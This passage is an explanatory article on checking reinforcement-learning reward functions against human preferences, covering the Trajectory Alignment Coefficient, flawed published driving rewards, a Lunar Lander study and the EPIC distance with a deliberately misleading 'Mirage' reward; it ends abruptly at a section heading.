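# Which behaviours to include when checking a reward function against human judgment

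## How a reward function is checked against human judgment

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a reward function scores what it did, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to raise the score. Some reward functions are rules that engineers write by hand, such as one point per unit of progress and minus five per collision. Others are reward models, which a computer learns from data, usually people's judgments. Either way, training raises the score whether or not it reflects what people want, so a mistake in the reward function can become a mistake in behaviour. Engineers look for such mistakes by collecting examples of behaviour, asking people which are better, and checking whether the reward function scores those higher.

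Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, ran a check of this kind on a small game called Hungry-Thirsty. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty, it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step, and its goal is to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. The researchers recorded 12 games by partly trained agents: four poor, four middling and four good. They ranked the games by the number of steps without hunger, which stood in for an expert's opinion. They then ranked the games by the total points a candidate reward function gave each one, and compared the two rankings on all 66 pairs of games. Eleven practitioners were asked to choose between two reward functions, one of which produced better agents after training.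 They chose correctly 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw a score summarising the comparison.

### The basic terms

A trajectory is one complete piece of behaviour: a robot's run, a game, or a language model's response to a prompt. Its return is the total reward it collects, usually with later rewards counting for less. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the return is

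G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward that comes a hundred steps later counts for about 37% of its face value. A language reward model typically gives one score to the whole response, and that score is the return.

The reward function scores the behaviour of a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Running a policy produces a rollout. Behaviour is on-policy if it comes from the policy that is or will be trained on the reward in question, and off-policy otherwise. A demonstration is a trajectory recorded from a person or expert doing the task, usually successfully.

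The test set consists of the trajectories, or pairs of trajectories, on which someone compares the reward function with human judgment. A disagreement is a trajectory or pair on which the two differ. Over-rating means high reward for behaviour that people judge bad, and under-rating means low reward for behaviour they judge good. The coverage distribution gives the probability that a source of behaviour puts each situation into the test set.

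Comparing whole trajectories matters because a reward function can score single steps sensibly and still rank whole trajectories wrongly. One candidate in the Hungry-Thirsty study gave −5 points for a step spent hungry and thirsty, 1.5 for hungry but not thirsty, 3.25 for thirsty but not hungry, and 5 for neither. That order is reasonable, but agents trained on these rewards averaged only about 1.2 steps without hunger per game, while the best possible policy achieves about 96. This is probably because an agent can stay at the water, drink, and collect 1.5 points a step without ever going to eat. Changing the 1.5 to 0 raised the average to about 32. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues gave the same game to 30 expert practitioners, and 53% of them wrote reward functions whose best policy was not the one they intended. The experts tended to judge each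 step separately, whereas the training algorithm optimises the sum of the rewards.

### Three questions a check can answer

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that can reach three states, A, B and C. The user likes A best, then B, then C, but the reward function ranks them A, C, B. The two rankings differ only on B against C, which is one comparison in three if all pairs come up equally often. A policy trained on this reward function will go to A, as the user wants, but if A is out of reach it will go to C, the state the user likes least.

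A single pair of behaviours that a reward function and people order differently is enough to show that they disagree, however the pair was found. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, calls the search for such mismatches the most powerful method he knows of for finding errors in a reward function. Finding no mismatch is much weaker evidence, because the result holds only for the pairs that someone tried. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, define a human-aligned reward function as one that correctly orders every pair in a given set of human preferences, so the same function can be aligned on one set and misaligned on a larger one.

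A toy example from both Knox and the Hungry-Thirsty study shows that a reward function can rank individual outcomes correctly but misrank a gamble between them. The function gives a return of 10 to a safe drive, 0 to a parked car and −50 to a crash, which is the right order. A gamble with a 90% chance of the safe drive and a 10% chance of the crash has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. This puts it above the parked car, but few people would accept a one-in-ten chance of crashing rather than stay parked.

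How often a reward function disagrees with human judgment depends on where the behaviours come from as well as on the reward function. Muslimani and colleagues use the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to compare the reward function's ordering of behaviours with the human ordering. Without ties, it is the number of pairs on which the two orderings agree, minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from 1 for full agreement to −1 for full reversal. The toy example with the gamble has six pairs, five of them in the right order, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

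They also tested how many trajectories the score needs. Across 54 reward functions, scores from 12 trajectories had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with scores from 1,200; with 100 trajectories it was 0.98. These results are encouraging about sample size, but they don't show whether the score would hold for other kinds of behaviour, since the sampling method was the same throughout. The researchers warn that trajectories from one region of the game can hide errors in another.

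Human judgments also contain errors. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), ten people who knew the racing game compared pairs of drives and agreed with one another 78.5% of the time. If every judge erred independently and equally often, that figure would imply that each was wrong on about 12% of pairs, so even a perfect reward function would disagree with a single judge that often. This is far more than many of the error rates that a check is meant to detect.

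The obvious way to check a reward function is to train a policy on it and watch what the policy does, which researchers call the rollout method. Gleave and colleagues point out that training takes a lot of resources and that a bad policy may be the fault of the training algorithm rather than the reward. They add that even when the policy does well, the reward may still contain an error, like the one about B and C, that appears only when the environment changes. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses the alignment coefficient instead, partly because training required too many resources in its environments and partly because the coefficient covers the ranking of all the test trajectories, not just the top ones. The paper acknowledges that this argument depends on a large and diverse enough test set.

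Agreement on a test set does not always predict the result of training. Ma and colleagues used a language model to write reward functions for the racing game and a second model, which could process video, to judge the resulting drivers. They then tested whether a reward function's agreement with stored preferences predicted which driver would win the comparison after training. The predictions were clearly better than chance only once the store held about 100 preferences. Theory can also bound the regret (the true value lost by optimising the wrong reward), but only if the coverage distribution includes the behaviour of trained policies.

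### Where the behaviour comes from

| Source | How it is produced |
|---|---|
| Random actions | A program picks each action by chance. |
| Demonstrations | A person or expert does the task, usually successfully, while someone records it. |
| On-policy rollouts | Researchers run the policy that is training, or will train, on the reward. |
| Hand-picked cases | A person chooses or writes particular trajectories. |
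| Optimised or adversarial samples | A search looks for trajectories with very high reward, or for ones that the reward function is likely to get wrong. The simplest search is best-of-n: sample n responses and keep the one with the highest reward. |
| Synthesised behaviour | A program or generative model builds trajectories, for example by altering or recombining recorded ones. |

### When a pair can reveal an error

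Suppose the true value of a drive is its progress minus 50 for each collision, but the reward function subtracts only 5. The penalty is a tenth of what it should be, but many comparisons don't reveal the error. A parked car scores 0 on both measures. Here is how it compares with three drives that each have one collision.

| Progress | True value | Reward | Which comes first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units | −47 | −2 | The parked car, on both |
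| 10 units | −40 | +5 | The parked car on true value, the drive on reward |
| 60 units | +10 | +55 | The drive, on both |

Only the middle drive exposes the error. The 3-unit drive is too short to make up for even a penalty of 5, and the 60-unit drive is long enough to make up for a penalty of 50. In general, a pair reveals an error when the two scores rank its members in opposite orders. The 60-unit drive gets 45 points too many and still passes, so a large gap between the scores is not enough.

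For any two drives, the scores clash if the extra progress one makes per extra collision is between 5 and 50. The scores never clash when both drives have the same number of collisions, so a test set of collision-free drives will miss this error no matter how large the set is. On a graph of extra progress against extra collisions, the pairs that reveal the error lie in a narrow wedge between lines of slope 5 and 50. If pairs fell in every direction equally often, about 5.6% would land in the wedge, but no real source of pairs guarantees such an even spread.

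Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, look at the same geometry from the side of the reward function. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as progress and collisions. Write w for the list of weights and Φ for a trajectory's discounted feature totals. If a person prefers trajectory B to trajectory A, any reward function that agrees must satisfy

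w · (Φ(B) − Φ(A)) > 0.

This inequality restricts the possible weights to a half-space, and each further preference adds another such constraint. In the car example, suppose the weight on progress is 1 and the collision penalty is unknown. Preferring the parked car to the 3-unit drive shows that the penalty is above 3. Preferring it to the 10-unit drive raises that lower limit to 10, and preferring the 60-unit drive to the parked car shows that the penalty is below 60. A reward function with a penalty of 5 fails the 10-unit comparison. One with a penalty of 12 passes all three but is still wrong by a factor of four.

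The most informative pairs tend to be the hardest to judge. Comparing drives of 49 and 51 units with staying parked would determine the penalty almost exactly. But people who value a collision at −50 find those drives about as good as staying parked, so they are most likely to make mistakes or contradict each other on these comparisons.

When the assumptions hold, a few well-chosen pairs can be enough for a useful check. Brown and colleagues showed that two preference questions could verify any robot in a small grid world with a goal, ordinary ground and water. The questions were whether the robot preferred reaching the goal to wandering, and whether it preferred crossing ground to crossing water. The proof requires that the robot acts optimally for its own reward and that human and robot share the same features. It guarantees only that the robot's best policies in that environment are also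 best for the human, so other pairs may still be in the wrong order. In a driving simulation with a simulated human, one test of six questions classified every reward function correctly. A pilot with real human labels reached 72% accuracy.

### What a random sample can establish

For most tasks nobody knows which pairs matter, so the usual approach is to check a sample. If a reward function is wrong on 0.1% of the cases from some source, checking 500 independent samples has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) of finding at least one disagreement. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 samples.

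The same calculation also works in reverse. If 500 samples contain no disagreement, the largest error rate compatible with that result at the 95% level is the p for which (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05, or about 0.6%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at roughly 3/n after n samples without an event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends the rule for samples larger than 30 and warns against concluding from "zero events detected" that a treatment is harmless.

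The 0.6% limit on the error rate applies only to rollouts from the same source as the sample. Finding no errors in 500 rollouts of a policy that acts at random puts no limit on the error rate for a skilled policy. Hand-picked cases give no limit because they aren't a random sample, and a deliberately skewed sample gives one only after reweighting to correct the skew.

Training makes the problem worse because it moves the policy towards whatever scores well. If one response in a thousand is bad but receives a higher reward than any good response, a random sample of 500 would probably contain no such response. Best-of-n with n = 1,000 would select one about 63% of the time, because only one of the thousand responses has to be of this kind. Researchers call it overoptimisation when raising the reward further lowers true quality. A low error rate on ordinary samples does not rule this out.

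### Why raw scores cannot simply be compared

So far the comparisons have used the order of the scores and not their size. One reason is that multiplying every reward by two changes all the numbers and none of the behaviour. Another is potential-based shaping. Engineers often add extra rewards as hints to speed up learning, and Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which hints are harmless. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential (a different use of the letter from the feature totals above), and add to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

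γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a trajectory, each later state's potential is added once and subtracted once, and the two cancel. With discounting and no end point, this leaves only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The total reward of every trajectory from that start shifts by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change. Any other kind of added reward can change the best policy in some environment. Knox describes a grid where each step towards the goal earns a point and other steps earn nothing. An agent can step away and back again forever, collecting points without reaching the goal. If the added reward were potential-based, each step away would lose what the step forward had gained.

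A reward function with shaping can therefore give a very different number from the one a person would give and still be correct. Gleave and colleagues remove the shaping before comparing two reward functions. Checking the order of trajectories instead avoids most of the difficulty, but Muslimani and colleagues prove that shaping is guaranteed to preserve the order only between trajectories with the same distribution of starting states. For example, if the potential is minus the distance to the destination, shaping adds the starting distance to each return. A drive that starts 10 units away with a return of 4 rises to 14, while a drive that starts 1 unit away with a return of 6 rises to 7. The order flips, although the best policy has not changed.

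Short clips carry a similar risk. If a recording stops partway, the potential of its last state does not cancel, which can reverse the ranking of two clips from the same start. For language models, the prompt corresponds to the starting state. A reward model can add any constant to the scores of all responses to one prompt without changing which response is best, so a higher score on one prompt than on another is not by itself evidence of a better response.

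## Driving and landing rewards checked on a few chosen trajectories

Researchers who train driving software by reinforcement learning often write a reward function by hand, train a policy on it, watch the policy drive, and adjust the reward until the driving looks acceptable. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 publications and closely studied the reward functions in ten of them. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and stopping conditions, so the study required a lot of correspondence. All eight teams that explained how they had designed their rewards had used trial and error.

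### A crash compared with a parked car

The best-known test in the paper needs only two trajectories. In one, a car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would choose the parked car, so a correct reward function must satisfy

G(crash) < G(parked),

where G is the return.

Nobody had to drive or simulate either trajectory. Knox and colleagues worked out the returns on paper from each published formula. They assumed that the good part of the drive earned as much reward as it plausibly could, that the route was 1 km long where a paper gave no better figure, and that later rewards counted in full. One reward function dropped out because collisions cannot happen in its task. The other nine gave these results:

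| Task | Penalty for a collision | Return for the crash | Return for the parked car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving, original CARLA reward | 0.00002 | 501 | 0 |
| Town driving with turn commands | 100 | 16,900 | 0 |
| Town driving with a motion planner | 50 | 174.8 | −3,711.2 |
| Town driving along a computed path | 1 | 599 | 25 |
| Roundabout | 10 | 601.5 | −50 |
| Highway | 10 | 673.9 | 0 |
| Racing video game | none | 532,980 | 0 |
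| Driving through a crowd | 1,000 × (speed² + 0.5) | −2,342 | −120 |
| Crossing an intersection | 10 | −10.1 | −1 |

Seven of the nine score the crash higher. (For the crowd task, the paper prints a crash return of −515.71, but the reward formula gives about −2,342, and the paper's later results agree with that figure. Either value puts the parked car first.)

The reward published with CARLA, an open driving simulator, shows how the error arises. It pays 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 0.00002 points for a collision that does maximum damage, and 2 points if the car ends up entirely in the wrong lane. Suppose the car covers 500 metres, reaches 60 km/h, swerves out of its lane and wrecks itself. Its return is

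500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002 ≈ 501.

The parked car gets 0. It would rank first only if the collision penalty exceeded 501, about 25 million times its actual size.

Most of the other reward functions that fail have much larger penalties but follow the same pattern. They give a reward at every step for speed or for keeping clear of other cars, so a car earns hundreds of points over half a route before it receives a single penalty. The two reward functions that pass penalize elapsed time and give no reward for movement, so a car cannot build up credit before it crashes. The racing game is a special case, and Knox and colleagues say that real-world safety standards should not apply to it.

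The result does not depend much on the assumptions. All seven crash returns are well above zero, so they would also be higher than the return of a parked car that scored 0. Most of the papers discounted later rewards during training, and restoring the discounting would make the error worse. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps per second, a penalty 30 seconds into the drive counts for only about 5% of its undiscounted value.

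### How much collision risk the rewards allow

The two reward functions that passed still had to face a harder test, which compares the parked car with a gamble between a successful trip and a crash. Let p be the chance of success at which the gamble and the parked car have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash).

Rearranging gives the number of successful trips per crash at this break-even point:

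p / (1 − p) = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(parked)).

The numerator is what a crash loses compared with staying parked, and the denominator is what a successful trip gains. At the intersection, a successful crossing has a return of 0.8, so the ratio is 9.1/1.8, or about 5. A car that crashes once for every six successful crossings would score better than one that stays parked. A crossing is about 20 metres long, and each crash adds half a crossing to the distance driven, so the break-even point is 0.11 km per collision. The crowd reward is stricter and breaks even at about 25 successful 40-metre trips per crash, or 1.02 km per collision.

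For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying that age group's rate of police-reported crashes by 37, a published estimate of the effect of alcohol. None of the nine reward functions requires safer driving than that. Even the crowd reward would favour driving with a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often, which puts the drunk teenagers at roughly 2,000 km per collision. The intersection reward would require driving as safe as the teenagers' only if its collision penalty rose from 10 to about 180,000.

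The comparison is rough, since a 20-metre crossing is not typical road and many minor collisions never reach the police, but a factor of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for such errors. The parked car's return is more sensitive to assumptions. In the crowd task it is −120 because Knox and colleagues assumed the car stayed parked for two minutes, with a penalty at every step. For the highway task, where stopping would be dangerous, they assumed instead that the car never set out and scored 0. The same assumption in the crowd task would put the parked car above even a successful trip, which scores −31.42. The reward would then look far too cautious instead of far too reckless, so a small modelling choice in a hand-built trajectory can determine which error the test finds.

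Designers have a practical reason to keep collision penalties low. An agent that loses 180,000 points per crash early in training may learn never to move, and so never gain the experience it needs. Knox and colleagues answer that training can start from a reasonably good policy, or with a small penalty that designers raise to its true value as the policy improves. They object to leaving the small penalty in place because it becomes less adequate as the driving improves.

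### What one pair leaves open

One reversed pair is enough to show that a reward function is flawed. Knox and colleagues point out that the reversal alone does not measure how serious the flaw is, although a strong human preference, as in the crash example, implies that it is serious. One pair also cannot show how common such errors are. The researchers chose two trajectories because people would strongly prefer one over the other, and did not sample drives at random. "Seven out of nine" is therefore a count of reward functions, and does not estimate the share of possible drives that each one misjudges.

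The pair also does not predict how often a trained car will crash. All nine reward functions give a successful trip the highest return of the three outcomes, so training still favours arriving safely when the policy can. Under the CARLA reward, for example, a successful trip earns 1,003 points and the crash earns 501. The error matters when the policy cannot arrive safely, for instance in weather so bad that a sensible person would stay at home.

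Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the published driving policies, and they suggest that designers would have noticed and fixed any that appeared in training. Trial and error had not removed the flaw, perhaps because a designer who watches a competent car complete its route does not see how the reward would score a crash relative to not driving.

Other errors only show up when other pairs of trajectories are compared. Thirteen of the 19 publications rewarded driving habits, such as staying in the centre of the lane or not changing lanes, as well as results. A penalty for changing lanes can discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Comparing the crash with the parked car cannot reveal this, because neither involves a lane change. If progress is measured as a fraction of the route, a taxi service that always stops halfway gets the same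 average score as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, although Knox and colleagues would prefer the second.

They also describe a way to build a pair from observed behaviour. The method starts with a trajectory that has something undesirable in it, changes it as little as possible to remove the undesirable part, and compares the returns of the two versions. If the original has the higher return, the reward function probably encourages the fault. This works well for diagnosing a problem, but only after someone has noticed it.

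### From one pair to a score

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani and colleagues introduced in 2025, turns many such comparisons into one number. Its full formula allows for ties:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that only the reward function ties, and Y is the number that only the person ties. This formula is called Kendall's tau-b.

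The earlier driving example had four items: a safe drive (return 10), a parked car (0), a crash (−50) and a gamble with a 10% chance of the crash. The reward function misordered only the gamble and the parked car, which gave a coefficient of 0.67. If the chance of a crash rose to one in six, the gamble's expected return would be 0, the same as the parked car's. The coefficient would then be 5/√(6 × 5), or 0.91, because a tie lowers the coefficient less than a reversal does.

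Of the nine published driving rewards, the seven that rank the crash above the parked car score 0.33 on the same four items, because they rank the parked car wrongly against both the crash and the gamble. The intersection reward scores 0.67. The crowd reward scores a perfect 1, because a 10% chance of crashing lowers the gamble's expected return to about −262, well below the parked car's −120. If the chance of crashing were 1%, the gamble's expected return would be about −55, and the crowd reward would rank it above staying parked. Most people would still refuse a 1% chance of crashing on a 40-metre trip, so the perfect score depends on which gamble the test includes.

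The coefficient also gives every pair the same weight. Twelve trajectories form 66 pairs, and a reward function that reverses only one of them scores (65 − 1)/66, or 0.97. The score is the same whether the reversed pair is a crash and a car that stays parked, or two nearly identical drives.

In the Hungry-Thirsty study, Muslimani and colleagues gave participants a version with a plot that linked each trajectory's place in the two rankings. One participant liked seeing exactly which trajectories were out of order, but the plot raised the share of correct choices only from 93% to 95%. The conditions were favourable, however, because the same metric ranked the trajectories for the imaginary expert and later judged the trained agents, so the expert made no mistakes about the goal.

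### Why the starting points must match

The trajectories in a pair must begin from the same state, or from the same distribution of states, because harmless shaping rewards can otherwise change their order. Muslimani and colleagues prove that whenever the two starting distributions differ, the order can always be reversed by giving a large enough potential to the states where one member of the pair starts more often. The proof assumes that trajectories never end.

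Only the trajectories within each pair need to share a starting point, so a test set can still cover many starting points. The Hungry-Thirsty trajectories all began in the corner with the water, and the food was always in the same other corner. This made the comparisons fair but left every other layout untested.

### Twelve trajectories from one source

Muslimani and colleagues advise practitioners to include qualitatively different behaviours. In their test of sample size, the Kendall correlation with scores from 1,200 trajectories rose from 0.83 for sets of 12 to 0.93 for sets of 25. Ignoring ties, this means that scores from 12 trajectories ranked two reward functions in the same order as scores from 1,200 about 91% of the time, and scores from 25 did so about 96% of the time. Results varied between samples, with a standard deviation of 0.105 for sets of 12 and 0.036 for sets of 25.

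The large and small sets came from the same sampling recipe, so a behaviour the recipe never produces would be missing from all 1,200 as well.

The paper's main text says that the trajectories came from agents partly trained on different reward functions, but the appendix says that the agents were partly trained on the true metric, the number of steps without hunger. It also says that the researchers sorted the resulting games into three groups (fewer than 30 steps without hunger, 30 to 59, and 60 or more) and drew four at random from each.

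It is worth asking whether agents trained on the true metric would ever behave like agents trained on a wrong reward. Take the faulty reward function from earlier, which pays −5 for a step spent hungry and thirsty, 1.5 for hungry but not thirsty, and 5 for neither. Here are rough returns for three possible games of 200 steps, without discounting:

| Game | Steps without hunger | Return under the faulty reward |
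|---|---|---|
| The agent stays at the water and is thirsty a tenth of the time | about 0 | 180 × 1.5 − 20 × 5 = 170 |
| The agent wanders about, always thirsty | about 0 | 200 × (−5) = −1,000 |
| The agent is neither hungry nor thirsty for 56 steps, and thirsty for half the rest | 56 | 56 × 5 + 72 × 1.5 − 72 × 5 = 28 |

The agent in the last row does best on the true metric. Comparing it with the agent that stays at the water exposes the faulty reward, which gives the agent at the water 170 points and the better agent 28. Comparing it with the thirsty wanderer does not expose the fault. But the wanderer and the agent at the water have almost the same true score, so a recipe that selects games by true score could pick either. The check needs games in which agents fail in different ways, and selecting by true score only guarantees that they succeed to different degrees.

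The actual set may well have included something like the drinker, since every agent started at the water. Participants who had the coefficient usually chose the better reward function, which suggests that the 12 games distinguished most of the good reward functions in the study from the bad ones. There are few ways to fail on a four-by-four grid, so half-trained agents may happen to behave the way a wrong reward would teach them to.

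That is less likely in a larger task. A novice driver who crashes after a few metres scores badly under almost any collision penalty. Exposing a penalty that is too small requires a car that drives well for some distance and then crashes, like the one Knox and colleagues imagined. Training on the true objective tends to remove this combination of skilled driving and a bad outcome.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, a newer paper, continues the practice by computing the coefficient on 500 trajectories from checkpoints of a policy trained on the true reward. In each round of work on their racing system, Ma and colleagues trained drivers on several candidate rewards, had a model compare the drivers, and added the results to the set used to screen the next round's candidates. This set was a more useful source because it contained behaviour that earlier, often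 faulty, reward functions had produced. However, it started empty, and a new candidate could still fail in a way that no earlier one had.

### Landing a spacecraft

In their follow-up paper, Muslimani and colleagues describe a more demanding study with more varied trajectories. The task was Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft has to land between two flags. Its reward is a weighted sum of eight features, including engine use, crashes and safe landings, and participants had to choose all eight weights.

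The trajectories came from agents trained on different reward functions. One author, acting as the expert, watched 148 pairs of video clips without seeing any scores and chose the better clip in each pair. The researchers picked 15 of these pairs at random to show to 11 practitioners. All 11 could see the return their current weights gave each clip, and six also saw the coefficient.

The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final reward function and ran 125 test landings for each one. On average, the agents landed on the pad 63% of the time when participants had the coefficient and 20% of the time when they didn't (one-sided p = 0.042). Participants with the coefficient also reported about 30% less mental workload.

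These results are encouraging but come from very few people. Four of the six reward functions designed with the coefficient led to a landing more often than not, compared with one of the five designed without it. A one-sided exact test on this simpler count gives a p-value of about 0.18. Both groups had the same clips and could check each pair themselves, so any benefit came from having the disagreements summed up in a number.

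The individual results are more informative about the test set. Three reward functions had coefficients below 0.5, and none produced a landing on the pad. The three with coefficients of 0.75 or more had success rates of 60%, 100% and 99%. Between these two groups, the coefficient predicted success poorly. In ascending order of coefficient, from 0.61 to 0.73, the success rates were 0%, 100%, 99%, 0% and 17%.

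Two reward functions from this middle range make a striking comparison:

| Feature | Weights that never led to a landing on the pad | Weights that always did |
|---|---|---|
| Change in distance from the pad | −1 | −1 |
| Change in speed | 0 | 0.1 |
| Change in tilt | −1 | −0.1 |
| Change in leg contact | 1 | 1 |
| Side engine, per step | −0.1 | 0 |
| Main engine, per step | −0.1 | 0 |
| Crash | −10 | −10 |
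| Safe landing | 10 | 10 |
| **Coefficient** | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The coefficients in the paper are consistent with counting all 148 pairs. If they were calculated that way, the failing reward function agreed with the expert on 124 pairs and the successful one on only 120.

The engine penalties may explain the difference. Running the main engine for 200 steps deducts 20 points, as much as the gap between a crash and a safe landing. An agent could therefore score higher by falling quickly than by descending carefully. The expert's choices would not necessarily reveal this. When both clips in a pair showed failures, the expert preferred a quick crash to hovering before an inevitable one, because it saved fuel. A reward function with engine penalties matches that preference, which counts in its favour even if the same penalties discourage landing during training.

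Drawing clips from agents trained on several reward functions made the set more varied, but the clips existed before the participants chose their weights. New weights could therefore lead to behaviour that no clip showed. The coefficient measured how well the weights ranked the behaviour in the existing clips, while the landing test measured the behaviour that the weights produced.

The researchers also tried having a computer, rather than a person, adjust the eight weights to raise the coefficient. To make this possible, they replaced the count of correctly ordered pairs with a smooth approximation. Across ten training runs on the expert's choices for the 148 pairs, the resulting reward functions led to landings on the pad 70% of the time on average. This was close to the result for participants who had the coefficient, but below the 100% achieved with the simulator's own reward.

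### Filling in the behaviour between two policies

A test set can also be too easy. In *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, Wang, Ou and colleagues compared trajectories from an expert policy with trajectories from a half-trained one on two tasks, a grid world with a locked door and a simulated running robot. On both tasks, the true reward got a perfect Trajectory Alignment Coefficient of 1. So did a reward with a large bonus for an irrelevant second goal, because the expert's trajectories still scored higher than the others under that reward.

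Their alternative, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, is the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient. The researchers first use the expert's trajectories to estimate how good each action is if the expert takes over afterwards. They then copy the half-trained policy and shift the copy towards the better actions in small steps. If the estimates are exact, every policy in the resulting chain is better than the one before. The researchers run these policies, rank them by their returns under the candidate reward, and use Spearman's correlation to measure how well that ranking matches the order of the chain.

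The true reward scored 0.98 in the grid world and 0.99 on the running robot, while the reward with the large bonus scored 0.48 and 0.52. Much of this improvement probably comes from the added policies rather than the new formula. The older coefficient can also compare policies, so it would have shown the same disorder if Wang and colleagues had applied it to the chain.

The method needs new rollouts and enough expert data to estimate the value of actions reliably. Its chain runs only from the half-trained policy to the expert, so the test would not include an agent that has learned to pursue the second goal. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a high score validates a reward function only for behaviour that the supplied trajectories cover.

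## A maze reward that looks correct under random and expert behaviour

Gleave and colleagues designed a reward function, Mirage, to pass checks like their own despite being wrong. The task was PointMaze, a simulation in which a small moving mass has to get around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one "mirage" state, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. This state is far from the agent, on the opposite side of the wall, and away from the best route to the goal.

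The true reward in this experiment was a known formula, which stood in for human judgment. The researchers could therefore compare Mirage with it on any step an agent might take, and use it to measure how well a policy trained on Mirage performed.

### How EPIC compares two reward functions

The researchers compared rewards using the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). Unlike the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares whole trajectories, EPIC works on single transitions, in which an agent in state s takes action a and arrives in state s′. EPIC removes any potential-based shaping from both rewards and then correlates what is left.

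To remove the shaping, EPIC replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM.

Here m(s) is the average reward for leaving state s when the action and the next state are random, and M is the average of m over all states. A high potential at s lowers both m(s) and the reward for every step out of s by the same amount, so subtracting m(s) cancels the effect. The term γm(s′) cancels the effect of the potential at the state where the step ends, and the last term cancels what remains.

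For example, suppose there are two states, home and goal, and the true reward is always 0. Someone adds shaping with a potential of 0 at home and 10 at the goal, and γ is 0.9. Moving from home to the goal now earns 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 points. If both next states are equally likely, the average reward is 4.5 for leaving home and −5.5 for leaving the goal, which makes M equal to −0.5. The corrected reward for the move is

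9 + 0.9 × (−5.5) − 4.5 − 0.9 × (−0.5) = 0,

which is the true reward.

EPIC then draws transitions from a coverage distribution and calculates the correlation ρ between the two corrected rewards. The distance between them is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 for rewards that rise and fall together perfectly, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for exact opposites. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the correlation, so it doesn't change the distance.

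Outside a benchmark, there is usually no true reward to compare with. Gleave and colleagues suggest learning a stand-in from a large set of human data. If the stand-in is within ε of the true reward, a candidate reward's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the stand-in plus ε.

### Mirage under three kinds of behaviour

The researchers measured distances using transitions from three sources: a random policy, an expert policy trained on the true reward, and a mixture that switched between the two with probability 0.05 at each step, or about every 20 steps on average.

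For comparison, they tested four learned rewards. One was learned from the true reward values of individual steps, and one from preferences between five-step clips. The other two came from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which uses expert demonstrations to train a reward function and a policy together. Here are the distances from the true reward, multiplied by 1,000, and the average true return of policies trained on each reward. Returns closer to zero are better.

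| Reward | Random | Expert | Mixture | Return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.19 |
| Learned from reward values | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.47 |
| Learned from preferences | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.57 |
| AIRL, states only | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 776 | 930 | 894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 |

Under random behaviour, Mirage looks better than both of the learned rewards that train good policies. Its distance of 17.0 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.9994 with the true reward. Under expert behaviour, its distance is 0.05, the same as EPIC gave for the true reward compared with itself, so the two are indistinguishable. The error shows up only under the mixture, where the distance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.68.

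The random data contained a warning sign. The 95% confidence interval for Mirage's distance ran from 3.49 to 35.2, whereas the intervals for the four learned rewards stayed within 1% of their averages. Mirage's interval was probably so wide because a few rare visits near the mirage determined the result, and their number varied from sample to sample. The expert data had no such sign, because Mirage's whole interval was close to zero.

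The researchers also compared whole trajectories by correlating the total returns of 131,072 games, which helped a little. With random behaviour, Mirage had a distance of 35.3, worse than the rewards learned from individual values (9.99) and from preferences (24.9). It still looked far better than the AIRL rewards (549 and 803), although it trained equally poor policies. With expert behaviour, its distance was below 0.01.

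Gleave and colleagues describe EPIC as fairly robust to the choice of coverage distribution. This holds for the four learned rewards, whose distances varied by less than a factor of two across the three sources and whose ranking never changed. Their errors were probably spread over many states, so any reasonably broad sample would include some. Mirage has all its error in one place, so its distance depends on whether the sample includes that place.

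### Why the mixture reached the mirage

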